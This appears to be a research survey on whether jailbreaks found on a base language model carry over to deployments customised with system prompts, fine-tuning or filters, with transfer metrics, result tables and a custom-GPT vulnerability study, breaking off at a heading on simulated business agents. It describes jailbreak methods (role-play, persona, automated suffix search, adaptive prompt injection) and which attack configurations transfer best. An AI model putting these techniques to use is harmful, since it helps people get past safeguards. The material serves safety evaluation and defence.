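# Do custom system prompts and fine-tuning stop a jailbreak from spreading across deployments of one AI model?

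## Operators, customised deployments and what it means for a jailbreak to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers mostly search for jailbreaks on a model as its developer released it. But many people use the model through products that other companies built by adapting it, such as a bank's help desk, a tutoring app or a tool for searching contracts. Whether a jailbreak found on the released model also works on the adapted versions determines how many of these products it affects.

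A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is an *operator*, and its version of the model is a *deployment*. In this report, the *base model* is the released, safety-trained model from which the deployments start, although machine-learning papers often use the term for the model before any safety training. A base model running without any operator's changes is in its *default configuration*. A jailbreak found on one model or deployment *transfers* when it succeeds on another.

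### What an operator can change

Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most companies. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which different organisations adapt one released model into a growing family of products for different tasks.

The easiest way to tailor a model is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator's software places before the user's messages. The model reads the instructions and messages together, so two products with different system prompts give it different inputs even when their users type identical words. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

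Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on the operator's own data. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and fine-tune only if they need more. It offers three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains on hundreds to thousands of worked examples. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. Reinforcement fine-tuning can work with a few dozen prompts, because the model generates its own answers and a scoring function rewards the good ones.

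Fine-tuning services often leave most of the model unchanged. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a comparatively small set of parameters instead of the full weights. The resulting deployment is the base model plus a small adjustment, though that adjustment can still change behaviour substantially. Microsoft also tells operators to run a fine-tuned chat model with the same system message they used in training, so operators often combine fine-tuning with a custom system prompt.

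An operator can also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI supplies a moderation model for this purpose, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the current version as omni-moderation. Google sells Model Armor, which applies safety policies to the traffic of an operator's AI agents. A filter can stop a jailbreak that would have worked on the model alone, and success rates measured without filters don't account for this.

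### What the main providers offer in late 2026

System prompts are available to operators everywhere. Fine-tuning is not, and for the strongest closed models it has become scarce.

OpenAI reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning interface. It is now winding that service down. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027.

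Anthropic's interface for its Claude models does not currently offer fine-tuning, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, though customers may ask their contact at the company about it. Customers could previously fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock. It is the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon offered this option in a single region and retired the model there on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Under the same schedule, Bedrock stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at the end of that month. Bedrock customers can still fine-tune Amazon's own Nova models, and since February 2026 they have been able to use reinforcement fine-tuning on some open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon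 Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, although that model is a generation behind the Gemini 4 models Google released the same month. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in spring 2026. By June it had extended reinforcement fine-tuning to GPT-5, but only for invited customers.

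None of this restricts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune those without asking.

Operators building on the newest closed models usually customise them with only a system prompt and some filters. Fine-tuned deployments mostly use open-weight models and older or smaller closed ones. This difference affects how to read the experiments. With an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same weights as the operator and search for jailbreaks in private for as long as they like.

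### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that this customisation acts as an unplanned defence. If every deployment differs enough from the base model, a jailbreak found on the base model will fail on the deployments, and an attacker will have to search for a new jailbreak for each one.

A jailbreak found by automatic search might well stop working in a customised deployment, because it is closely fitted to the conditions it was found under. The search edits a string of text piece by piece, keeping the edits that make a compliant answer more probable. It computes those probabilities with one set of weights and one surrounding text, and an operator changes at least one of the two. Jailbreaks in plain language, such as a request presented as fiction, presumably depend less on exact wording.

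However, a customised deployment shares nearly everything with its base model, including the safety training that the jailbreak bypassed. Customisation can also help the attacker, because a new instruction or further training can weaken refusals as well as disrupt an attack.

Jailbreaks had already transferred between entirely different models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to search automatically for suffixes to append to harmful requests. The suffixes worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suspected that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the small models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, jailbreaks transfer more easily between related models.

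### Two kinds of attacker

What the hypothesis is worth depends on what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon, needs only one deployment to provide it, or the base model itself if the public can access it. Variation between deployments may even help the attacker by offering more places to try.

An attacker who wants to subvert a particular deployment has no such freedom. Getting a bank's assistant to disclose another customer's records, or a purchasing agent to place a fraudulent order, requires an attack that works on that assistant, under that operator's prompt, weights and filters. The base model in its default configuration has no customer records to disclose. So even if the hypothesis is entirely right, it protects operators against targeted subversion and does very little to keep content from someone who will take it anywhere.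 (How much extra work the targeted attacker faces is a question about costs, which needs the measured transfer rates first.)

Researchers usually test a jailbreak by giving the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. That count is close to what the content-seeker cares about, but it is only a rough proxy for whether someone could hijack a company's assistant.

Attackers also differ in their access to the target, and Tan and colleagues sort attacks on that basis. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal activity. With black-box access, they can send queries and read the replies. With no-box access, they get no feedback from the target. In their own study, the attacker has full access to the released model but none to the fine-tuned target, and does not know the operator's training data or settings.

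That condition makes the attack harder than it usually is in practice. Most commercial assistants answer anyone who types into them, so a real attacker can usually try a jailbreak, watch it fail and adjust it to the deployment. A high transfer rate without access to the target is therefore strong evidence that deployments are exposed. A low rate is much weaker evidence that they are safe, because it leaves out this *adaptive attacker*.

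### Measuring success and transfer

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. A judge here is any procedure that reads the model's response and returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. For *N* attack prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a model *f*,

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ Judge(*f*(*x*ᵢ)).

Published results often report attack success rate (ASR) as if it depended only on the model and the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it as ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*), a function of the model *m*, the attack *a* and the "operational state" *s*, which in their experiments means the system prompt. Most earlier tests in effect cover only the default *s*. The same scheme can include fine-tuning if *configuration* means both the system prompt and any change to the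 weights. The question is then how ASR changes when the configuration varies but the original model and the attack stay the same.

Comparing overall success rates is not quite enough to establish whether jailbreaks transfer. Of 100 prompts, 60 might succeed on the base model and 60 on a deployment, but only 30 on both. The success rate would be the same even though 30 jailbreaks had stopped working and 30 others had started. Detecting this requires comparing the results for each prompt.

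Tan and colleagues do so with the transfer success rate (TSR), which counts a prompt only if it succeeds on both models:

TSR = (1/*N*) × Σ Judge(source(*x*ᵢ)) × Judge(target(*x*ᵢ)).

The denominator is all the prompts, including those that never worked on the source. The *retained share* has the same numerator but divides by only the prompts that worked on the source. An invented example with 100 prompts shows how much the two can differ.

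| | Works on the deployment | Fails on the deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the base model | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Fails on the base model | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The transfer success rate is 24 out of 100, or 24%. The retained share is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The attack success rate on the deployment is 30%, because it also includes six prompts that failed on the base model but work on the deployment. An attacker who tested only on the base model would have discarded those six.

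The transfer success rate is the success rate on the source multiplied by the retained share (here 60% × 40% = 24%), so it mixes the strength of the attack with its ability to carry over. A weaker attack that works on only 24% of prompts, but still works on all of them after transfer, has the same transfer success rate with a retained share of 100%. The retained share is the better measure for testing the hypothesis, which is about how many working jailbreaks customisation breaks. However, it is erratic when the source has few successes. If only two prompts work on the base model, the retained share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

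The retained share also needs a baseline, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Some jailbreaks that worked once will fail on a second try against the same model, so a retained share below 100% does not by itself show that customisation had an effect. Park and colleagues therefore set temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero. That removes most of the problem on a researcher's own machine, but it may not on a commercial service. Anthropic warns that identical inputs to its models can produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

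### Why the judge matters

All of these rates depend on the judge, and studies use different ones.

The simplest judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. It needs little computation and is easy to repeat, but it counts nonsense or a change of subject as a jailbreak, and it can count a harmful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. Other researchers use a classifier, a model trained to label responses as harmful or not. Tan and colleagues use one built on a language model. Others give a general-purpose model the request and the response and ask for a verdict, as Park and colleagues do with GPT-4. This verdict can depend on the wording of the question and the version of the model. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4 models still on its service for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so later teams may not be able to use the same judge.

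Jailbreak success is harder to judge on customised deployments, because customisation changes how a model refuses. An airline's assistant may decline a request for malware by offering to help with a booking. A keyword judge, which checks for stock refusal phrases, then records a successful jailbreak. A classifier trained on the ordinary style of released models can also misjudge a deployment that answers in character or in a fixed format. The judge then makes more mistakes on the deployment than on the base model, and the resulting difference in measured success rates looks like an effect of customisation.

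Errors also compound in the transfer success rate, because each prompt needs two correct verdicts. A judge that misses one real success in ten, independently on each model, will find only 81% of the prompts that work on both. A gap of ten or twenty percentage points between two studies with different judges may therefore reflect the judges rather than the deployments. Comparisons within one study, where the same judge scores every configuration, are safer, provided the judge classifies customised refusals as accurately as standard ones.

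## How a different system prompt changes the success of a fixed jailbreak

The simplest test of the hypothesis is to change only the system prompt and keep the weights and the jailbreak the same. It is also the closest to how operators customise the newest closed models. Three teams have run versions of it, all on small or old models.

### Moving jailbreaks between system messages

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), an anonymous conference submission, compares a short system message, a long one and no system message on models from the GPT-3.5 era. The short message is one sentence telling the model that it is a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. The long message is a paragraph forbidding harmful, unethical or illegal content and false information.

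The researchers tested GPT-3.5, two sizes of Vicuna and four versions of Meta's Llama 2, two of them without safety training. For each model and each system message, they collected 300 successful jailbreaks using GPTFuzzer, a tool that generates variations on templates written by people. They then ran each set on the same model under the other two messages, and a trained classifier judged the responses. Since every jailbreak had worked under its original message, the success rate under a new message is the share that still work. The table gives this share, in per cent, for the five chat models.

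| Found under | Tested under | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-13b-chat | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | Long | 13.6 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| No message | Short | 16.7 | 31.0 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| Short | Long | 38.0 | 13.7 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 97.0 |
| Short | No message | 80.6 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| Long | Short | 83.6 | 34.3 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 97.7 |
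| Long | No message | 91.0 | 36.3 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 95.7 |

Of the jailbreaks found without a system message, only 7% still worked under the long one on Llama-2-7b-chat, and 13.6% did on GPT-3.5. If an attacker searched for jailbreaks on either model's default configuration, most of them would fail against a deployment that added one paragraph of safety instructions. On GPT-3.5, only 16.7% still worked under the short system message, a sentence that forbids nothing.

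The result was very different in the other direction. Of the jailbreaks found on GPT-3.5 under the long message, 91% still worked after the researchers removed it. This makes sense if the long message is mainly an extra obstacle, because a jailbreak that gets past it will usually work without it, whereas one found without the message never had to get past it. For six of the seven models, a larger share of jailbreaks kept working when the long message was removed than when it was added, although the difference was small for Vicuna. The exception was the smaller Llama 2 without safety training, on which 69% kept working when the message was removed and 76% when it was added.

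The asymmetry matters because attackers choose which configuration to search on. A stricter system prompt protects a deployment mainly against attackers who searched for jailbreaks on an easier configuration, such as the default. Anyone who can set a system prompt on the base model can search under a stricter one instead, and the jailbreaks they find should carry over better to the deployments.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, however. On Llama-2-7b-chat, only 36.3% of the jailbreaks found under the long message still worked without it. When the researchers kept the long message but reworded it, 29.3% still worked. On this model, changing the text broke about two-thirds of the jailbreaks, whether or not the change made the model stricter. Even jailbreaks in ordinary language, like these, can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text.

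Some of the losses are probably due to chance, but the researchers did not rerun the jailbreaks under an unchanged system message to measure how many. The closest comparison is their test of replacing the empty system message with the single word "None", after which 70.7% of the jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5 and 46.0% still worked on Llama-2-7b-chat. If those figures are a rough measure of the effect of a trivial change, the long message stopped many more jailbreaks than a trivial change would.

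For every switch between system prompts, at least 81% of the jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna still worked afterward. Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak under any system prompt that changing the prompt made little difference.

The researchers also asked whether longer system messages protect better, but their experiment cannot answer this because only the long message contained explicit safety instructions. A long operator prompt about train timetables might give none of the same protection.

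### Personality descriptions and job roles

Operators often write a system prompt to set a role or a tone. Park and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used three established automatic attacks. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly. LAA searches for text to add to the request, guided by the probabilities the target model assigns to its next words. AutoDAN evolves prompts written by people and requires full access to the target model.

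For each of 50 harmful requests, the team prepared an attack on the default configuration and sent the same text to the model under five other system prompts. Each of these prompts describes a person with one of the "Big Five" traits from personality psychology. Each request accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. The table shows this rate, in per cent, for seven of the 21 pairs of model and attack.

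| Attack and model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| LAA, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| LAA, Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| LAA, Vicuna-7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
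| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The largest drop in success supports the hypothesis. AutoDAN succeeded on 27 of the 50 requests against the default Llama-3.1-8B but on only one under the agreeable persona, so at most one of the 27 working jailbreaks (less than 4%) carried over.

The sharpest rise was in LAA's success against Llama-2-7B, from one request on the default model to 29 under the conscientious persona. At least 28 attack prompts that failed on the default model therefore worked on the customised one, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

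The success rate rose in 52 of the 105 combinations of persona, model and attack, fell in 33 and stayed the same in 20. At least one of the five personas raised the rate in 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, and at least one lowered it in 12. The count of 18 makes the danger look more regular than it is, because the highest of five results will often beat a single baseline by chance, and in nine of those pairs even the worst persona added no more than two successful requests out of 50.

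The default success rate explains part of this pattern, since a rate near 0% or 100% can move far in only one direction. Under LAA, the success rate was 88% for the default Llama-3-8B and 90% for the default Llama-3.1-8B, and all ten persona results for those two models were lower. Although the default rates were similar, the lowest persona result was 72% for one model and 38% for the other.

The jump on Llama-2-7B also appears in a larger sample of 520 requests from the same collection, AdvBench, where the conscientious persona raised LAA's success from 1.5% to 53.9%. But the persona did not make the model easier to jailbreak in general. On two other collections of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, success stayed at 0% under every persona. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team used a more lenient one for those two collections.

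The jailbreak's success also depended on the type of request. Among the 520 AdvBench requests, only 12% of those for malicious software failed under every system prompt, including the default, compared with 67% of those for terrorist content, although that category had only 12 requests.

The gaps between personas also depend on how random the model's output is. Park and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. When they raised the temperature to 1, LAA's success rate on the default Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 20%, and the gaps between personas narrowed. With AutoDAN, the gaps were small at temperature zero and widened as the temperature rose. Part of the jump from 2% to 58% therefore reflects how secure the default model looks at temperature zero.

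Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under every system prompt, including the personas. An operator who tested a new system prompt with a few openly harmful questions would therefore have seen no problem, even on the model where LAA's success had risen to 58%.

The team also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Backend Engineer", since few operators would deploy a neurotic assistant. Under LAA, the default success rate on Llama-2-13B was 14%. It rose under 11 of the roles, stayed the same under one and fell under three, ranging from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised the success rate, from a default of 2% to between 10% and 86%.

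Park and colleagues then repeated LAA's search with the persona already in place, as an attacker who knew the operator's prompt might do. This did not make the attacks more successful overall. On Llama-2-7B with the conscientious persona, attacks prepared on the default configuration succeeded 56% of the time and those prepared under the persona 54%, according to a keyword judge. In about 80% of cases the search ended with exactly the same added text.

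That result counts against one version of the hypothesis, that a jailbreak fails on a deployment because the search fitted it too closely to the default configuration. The search found much the same attack either way, but the model's response to it varied. The team links this difference to a refusal-related pattern in the model's internal activity. The result covers only one attack at its standard settings, and a more flexible search might well have benefited from access to the persona.

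### One hundred system prompts on one model

Five personas and 15 roles are a small sample of the system prompts operators write. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested 100 system prompts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Another language model wrote the prompts to resemble those in realistic deployments. They cover six types: safety rules, tone, persona, restrictions on format or subject, task instructions and specialist domains.

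The team sent the same 2,622 attack prompts to every version and found success rates between 22.1% and 79.6%. Chance cannot explain a range that wide, because with so many prompts, random variation would move each rate by only about two points in either direction.

Helm and colleagues took a ready-made collection of multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages, and used only the last message of each. Unlike in the other two experiments, they did not search for jailbreaks on the default Gemma and then try them under other system prompts. The results show how much a system prompt can change a model's response to a fixed set of attacks, but not what share of the jailbreaks that worked on the default configuration would still work under a different prompt.

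The 57-point range also includes prompts with explicit safety rules, one of the six types. These prompts may well account for some of the lowest success rates, so the range among prompts that never mention safety could be narrower.

A bigger problem is that Helm and colleagues relied mainly on a keyword judge, which counted any response of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 stock refusal phrases. Refusals made in character, changes of subject and requests for clarification are therefore wrongly counted as successes when they contain none of those phrases. System prompts that restrict the subject or set a character are likely to produce more of these responses, so the judge's errors probably vary with the system prompt, which is the variable being tested.

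The attack set also includes a category of harmless requests as a control. If those count towards the overall rate, answering them helpfully raises a model's "attack success" score, so a model whose system prompt makes it refuse everything off-topic would score lower. Some of the range may therefore reflect general willingness to answer rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

Park and colleagues tested a keyword judge of this kind against three experts, who labeled 100 responses from the team's own experiments. The keyword judge agreed with the experts on 62% of the responses and counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% and counted about 5% of the failed attacks as successes. Park and colleagues' list of phrases differed from Helm and colleagues', so the figures don't carry over directly, but both keyword judges have the same weakness.

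Helm and colleagues checked their keyword judge against a language model on 79 models. The keyword judge gave higher success rates, but the two ranked the models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87. This supports using the keyword judge to compare models, but it is weaker support for using it to compare system prompts, because the 79 models had no system prompt and so no operator's role to stay in when they refused.

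Using a language model as the judge can also skew the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that 12 differently worded instructions to the same judge produced harmful-response rates ranging from 13.3% to 37.5% for one model, DeepSeek V3. The exact endpoints of 22% and 80% for Gemma are therefore unreliable. It is safer to conclude that some system prompts leave the model much easier to attack than others, since Park and colleagues found the same with a better judge.

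### Whether an operator can predict the effect

Operators could avoid dangerous system prompts if they could predict each prompt's effect. The direction of the effect is fairly predictable when the prompt tells the model how to handle harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that gave different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They used safe and unsafe requests, without jailbreaks.

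A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth borrowed a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it wrongly refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

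*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

System prompts mostly changed *c*, the models' threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it moved in the same direction on all 13 models. The effect on *d*′, their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, was much smaller and differed between models. For a model with a typical *d*′ of 2.4, that drop in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and wrongful refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more readily without improving their ability to tell the requests apart.

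Safety instructions can also help against jailbreaks, as the long message in the 2024 experiment did. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of JailbreakBench attacks that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, though more than a quarter still got through.

When a system prompt isn't about safety, its wording is a poor guide to how it will affect jailbreak success. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the largest rise in success came from the conscientious persona, described as someone cautious who considers the consequences of their actions. The agreeable persona, described as someone moral who tries to do the right thing, produced the largest fall, which was on Llama-3.1-8B. Under the same attack, it raised success on Mistral-7B from 8% to 18%.

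A role's effect on the jailbreak's success on one model doesn't predict its effect on another, even in the same family. "Frontend Developer" raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B to 68% but lowered it on Llama-2-13B to 6%. The philosophy tutor was the most dangerous of the 15 roles on Llama-2-13B but one of the safer ones on Llama-2-7B. Across all the roles, the rank correlation between success rates on the two models is close to zero.

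The effect is more stable for a given model and attack. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them with LAA on Llama-2-13B. The five personas ranked in the same order by average success rate as they had with the original prompts, from 46.8% for openness to 18.4% for agreeableness. The meaning of the prompt evidently matters, not just its exact words. But the rates were less stable than their order, since the attack had succeeded only 6% of the time with the original agreeableness prompt.

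An operator could instead test the finished deployment without sending thousands of prompts. Helm and colleagues sent a small number of probes to each version of Gemma and compared its answers with those of versions they had already tested in full, to identify the quarter of versions most open to attack. On a scale where random guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification 1, five probes scored 0.62 and 50 scored 0.86. Although the method needs a set of already tested deployments and inherits the flaws of the judge used in the full tests, it works much better than guessing from the system prompt.

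### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 and Vicuna are several generations old, and no open model in the three experiments has more than 13 billion parameters. The evidence from frontier models is indirect.

Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like the smaller models, all three refused more readily under the prompts that stressed refusing. But to save money, the researchers gave each model only 28 to 30 requests, again without jailbreaks. A person who checked 105 of these models' answers agreed with the automatic judge's label on only 69%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that offered safe help instead of what the user had asked for.

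*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed attack with and without an adversarial system prompt. Removing the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 93.7% to 39.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised it from 78.7% to 93.7% on GPT-4o, and barely changed it on GPT-5. No honest operator would write such a prompt, but the results suggest that models much larger than Llama 2 can also respond in opposite ways to the same change in system prompt.

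General benchmarks don't measure how a jailbreak's success changes under different operators' system prompts. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, measures how much jailbreaks raise a system's rate of unsafe responses, which was 7.57 percentage points overall. It uses single prompts and assumes the attacker has no access to system prompts or deployment settings.

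A repeat of these experiments on current models would also need attacks that adapt to the target, because fixed attacks can make a vulnerable model look safe. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven web-browsing agents against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, with the lowest rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the attacker could revise each injection over as many as 64 attempts, success rose to 65% against GPT-5.5, 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

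## The same attacks tried on thousands of customised assistants and on simulated agents

The experiments on system prompts changed one text at a time on a few small models. Real operators change more and often use stronger models. One research team sent a fixed set of prompts to thousands of live assistants, and in three competitions attackers targeted simulated business agents. These tests are larger and closer to practice, but they control fewer variables, so it is harder to tell how customisation affected the results.

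### Seven prompts sent to OpenAI's custom GPTs

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, which they can publish in the company's online store. The builder writes standing instructions and can add reference files, tools such as web search, and links to outside services, none of which changes the model's weights.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, randomly sampled about 5% of a catalogue of 349,000 custom GPTs and found that 14,904 of those sampled were still online. A program operated the website as a user would, sent each assistant the same seven prompts and recorded whether the assistant was vulnerable. The team doesn't explain how it judged the responses.

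The published results cover fewer assistants than the headline number. The store's category counts add up to 4,648 because the team reports on only 200 assistants from each of two catch-all categories that hold most of the sample. The team also sent the prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models without any customisation.

| What the prompt sought | Custom GPTs on which it worked (%) | Worked on ChatGPT-4? | Other OpenAI models on which it worked (of 7) |
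|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives instructions, through role-play | 96.5 | Yes | 3 |
| The builder's own instructions | 92.9 | No | 0 |
| A phishing email | 91.2 | No | 0 |
| A social-engineering message | 80.1 | No | 0 |
| Code that records keystrokes, through a scene in a play | 69.5 | Yes | 1 |
| Piracy websites, through reverse psychology | 51.4 | No | 4 |
| A "do everything now" persona without restrictions | 6.0 | Yes | 0 |

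Only 20 of the 4,248 assistants in the store's seven named categories (0.47%) resisted all seven prompts. The paper's introduction gives 31.36% as the share that failed every test, but in the detailed counts that is the share that failed six, and only 2.47% failed all seven. The higher figure cannot be right, because an assistant that failed every test must have accepted the persona, and only about 6% did.

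Some of these prompts are not jailbreaks. The phishing prompt is a direct request for an email that impersonates a bank, and the social-engineering prompt is a direct request for a message to lure someone to a fake company login page. Neither contains a trick to get round a refusal, so their success shows how readily the assistants comply with such requests, not whether a jailbreak carries over between them. The reverse-psychology prompt is a question about which piracy sites to avoid, which an honest user might also ask.

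The request for keystroke-recording code is a better test. The assistants refused when the team asked for it directly, but 69.5% complied when the team presented the same request as part of a play. The role-play prompt is the most striking case, since the same text worked on 4,486 of 4,648 assistants with different instructions. But without knowing how the team judged the responses, it is hard to tell how many contained usable instructions and how many only played along with the story.

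Only the prompt designed to extract the builder's instructions targeted something specific to the deployment. The study is therefore much more informative about attackers who want forbidden content than about those who want to subvert a particular assistant.

### Whether customisation made the assistants weaker

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that custom GPTs inherit weaknesses from OpenAI's models and often amplify them. The table seems to support this, since three prompts that failed on all eight uncustomised models worked on at least 80% of the assistants. One of the three was a prompt to reveal the operator's instructions, which an uncustomised model doesn't have, so that comparison means little and the support comes mainly from the phishing and social-engineering requests.

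The models being compared also differ in age. The assistants date from November 2023 to January 2024. Of the eight comparison models, only ChatGPT-4 is from the same period. The other seven came out later, and OpenAI may have trained them to refuse more.

It is also unclear which model the assistants were running on. When the team asked the 21 assistants that had resisted every attack, including one from a catch-all category, 11 would not answer, six named GPT-4 Turbo and four named ChatGPT-4. Of the 114 that had failed against every attack, 81 named GPT-4 Turbo and 33 named ChatGPT-4. Language models are unreliable about their own version, and OpenAI hosts these assistants and can move them to a newer model without the builder doing anything. If the answers are right, the comparison has a different problem, because most of the assistants that answered were running on GPT-4 Turbo, which is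 not among the eight models the team tested.

The team infers from the same answers that an assistant's resistance depends on its builder's precautions rather than on the underlying model. That may be true, but the evidence is thin because more than half of the resistant assistants refused to name a model.

Customisation could well have weakened the assistants, as some role and personality prompts weakened small models in the controlled experiments. But to show that it did, the team would have needed to run the same prompts repeatedly on the exact model behind the assistants, with and without the builders' instructions.

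The differences between categories of assistant are better evidence that customisation had some effect. The keystroke-recording prompt worked on 88% of programming assistants but only 39% of image-generation ones. The social-engineering request worked on 94% of productivity assistants and 55% of programming ones. If all the assistants ran on the same model, its age cannot explain these gaps, unless the team tested the categories at different times and OpenAI changed the model in between. Customisation might explain them if, for instance, it makes a programming assistant more likely to write code of any kind. The gaps show that some kinds of customised assistant resist better than others, but not whether customisation makes the model safer or less safe than the default.

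### The persona that few assistants adopted

If ChatGPT-4 is treated as the base model, three of the study's jailbreaks worked on it, and they carried over to 97%, 69% and 6% of the assistants. The 6% is for the "do everything now" persona, a variant of a well-known type of jailbreak that tells the model to become a character without restrictions. This is the only result in the study that clearly fits the hypothesis, because the jailbreak worked on the default model but failed on 94% of the deployments.

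The same gap could arise without customisation. The assistants might have resisted the persona only because they ran on a later model than the ChatGPT-4 in the comparison, or on a later version of it. All seven newer OpenAI models also resisted the persona, and developers have had plenty of time to train against such a widely shared trick.

The results by category suggest that customisation contributed to the drop. The persona worked on 37 of 192 image-generation assistants (19%) and 61 of 465 writing assistants (13%), but on only 18 of 913 education assistants (2%). A newer model would presumably lower the rate in every category and would not by itself produce a tenfold difference between them. Yet even among the image-generation assistants, the persona failed on 81% after having worked on ChatGPT-4, so a change of model may still account for most of the drop.

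The test also measures less than the other six, because its prompt asks the assistant only to confirm with a set phrase that it has adopted the persona. An assistant might give the phrase and still refuse the next harmful request. Another might be easy to jailbreak but omit the phrase because its instructions fix how it opens a conversation.

One persona prompt is also a poor sample of persona attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested many variants of two other attacks and found that the best single variant failed on some harmful requests that other variants got through. An attacker who could try several wordings of the persona might have succeeded on many of the assistants that resisted this one.

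### Attacks on simulated business agents

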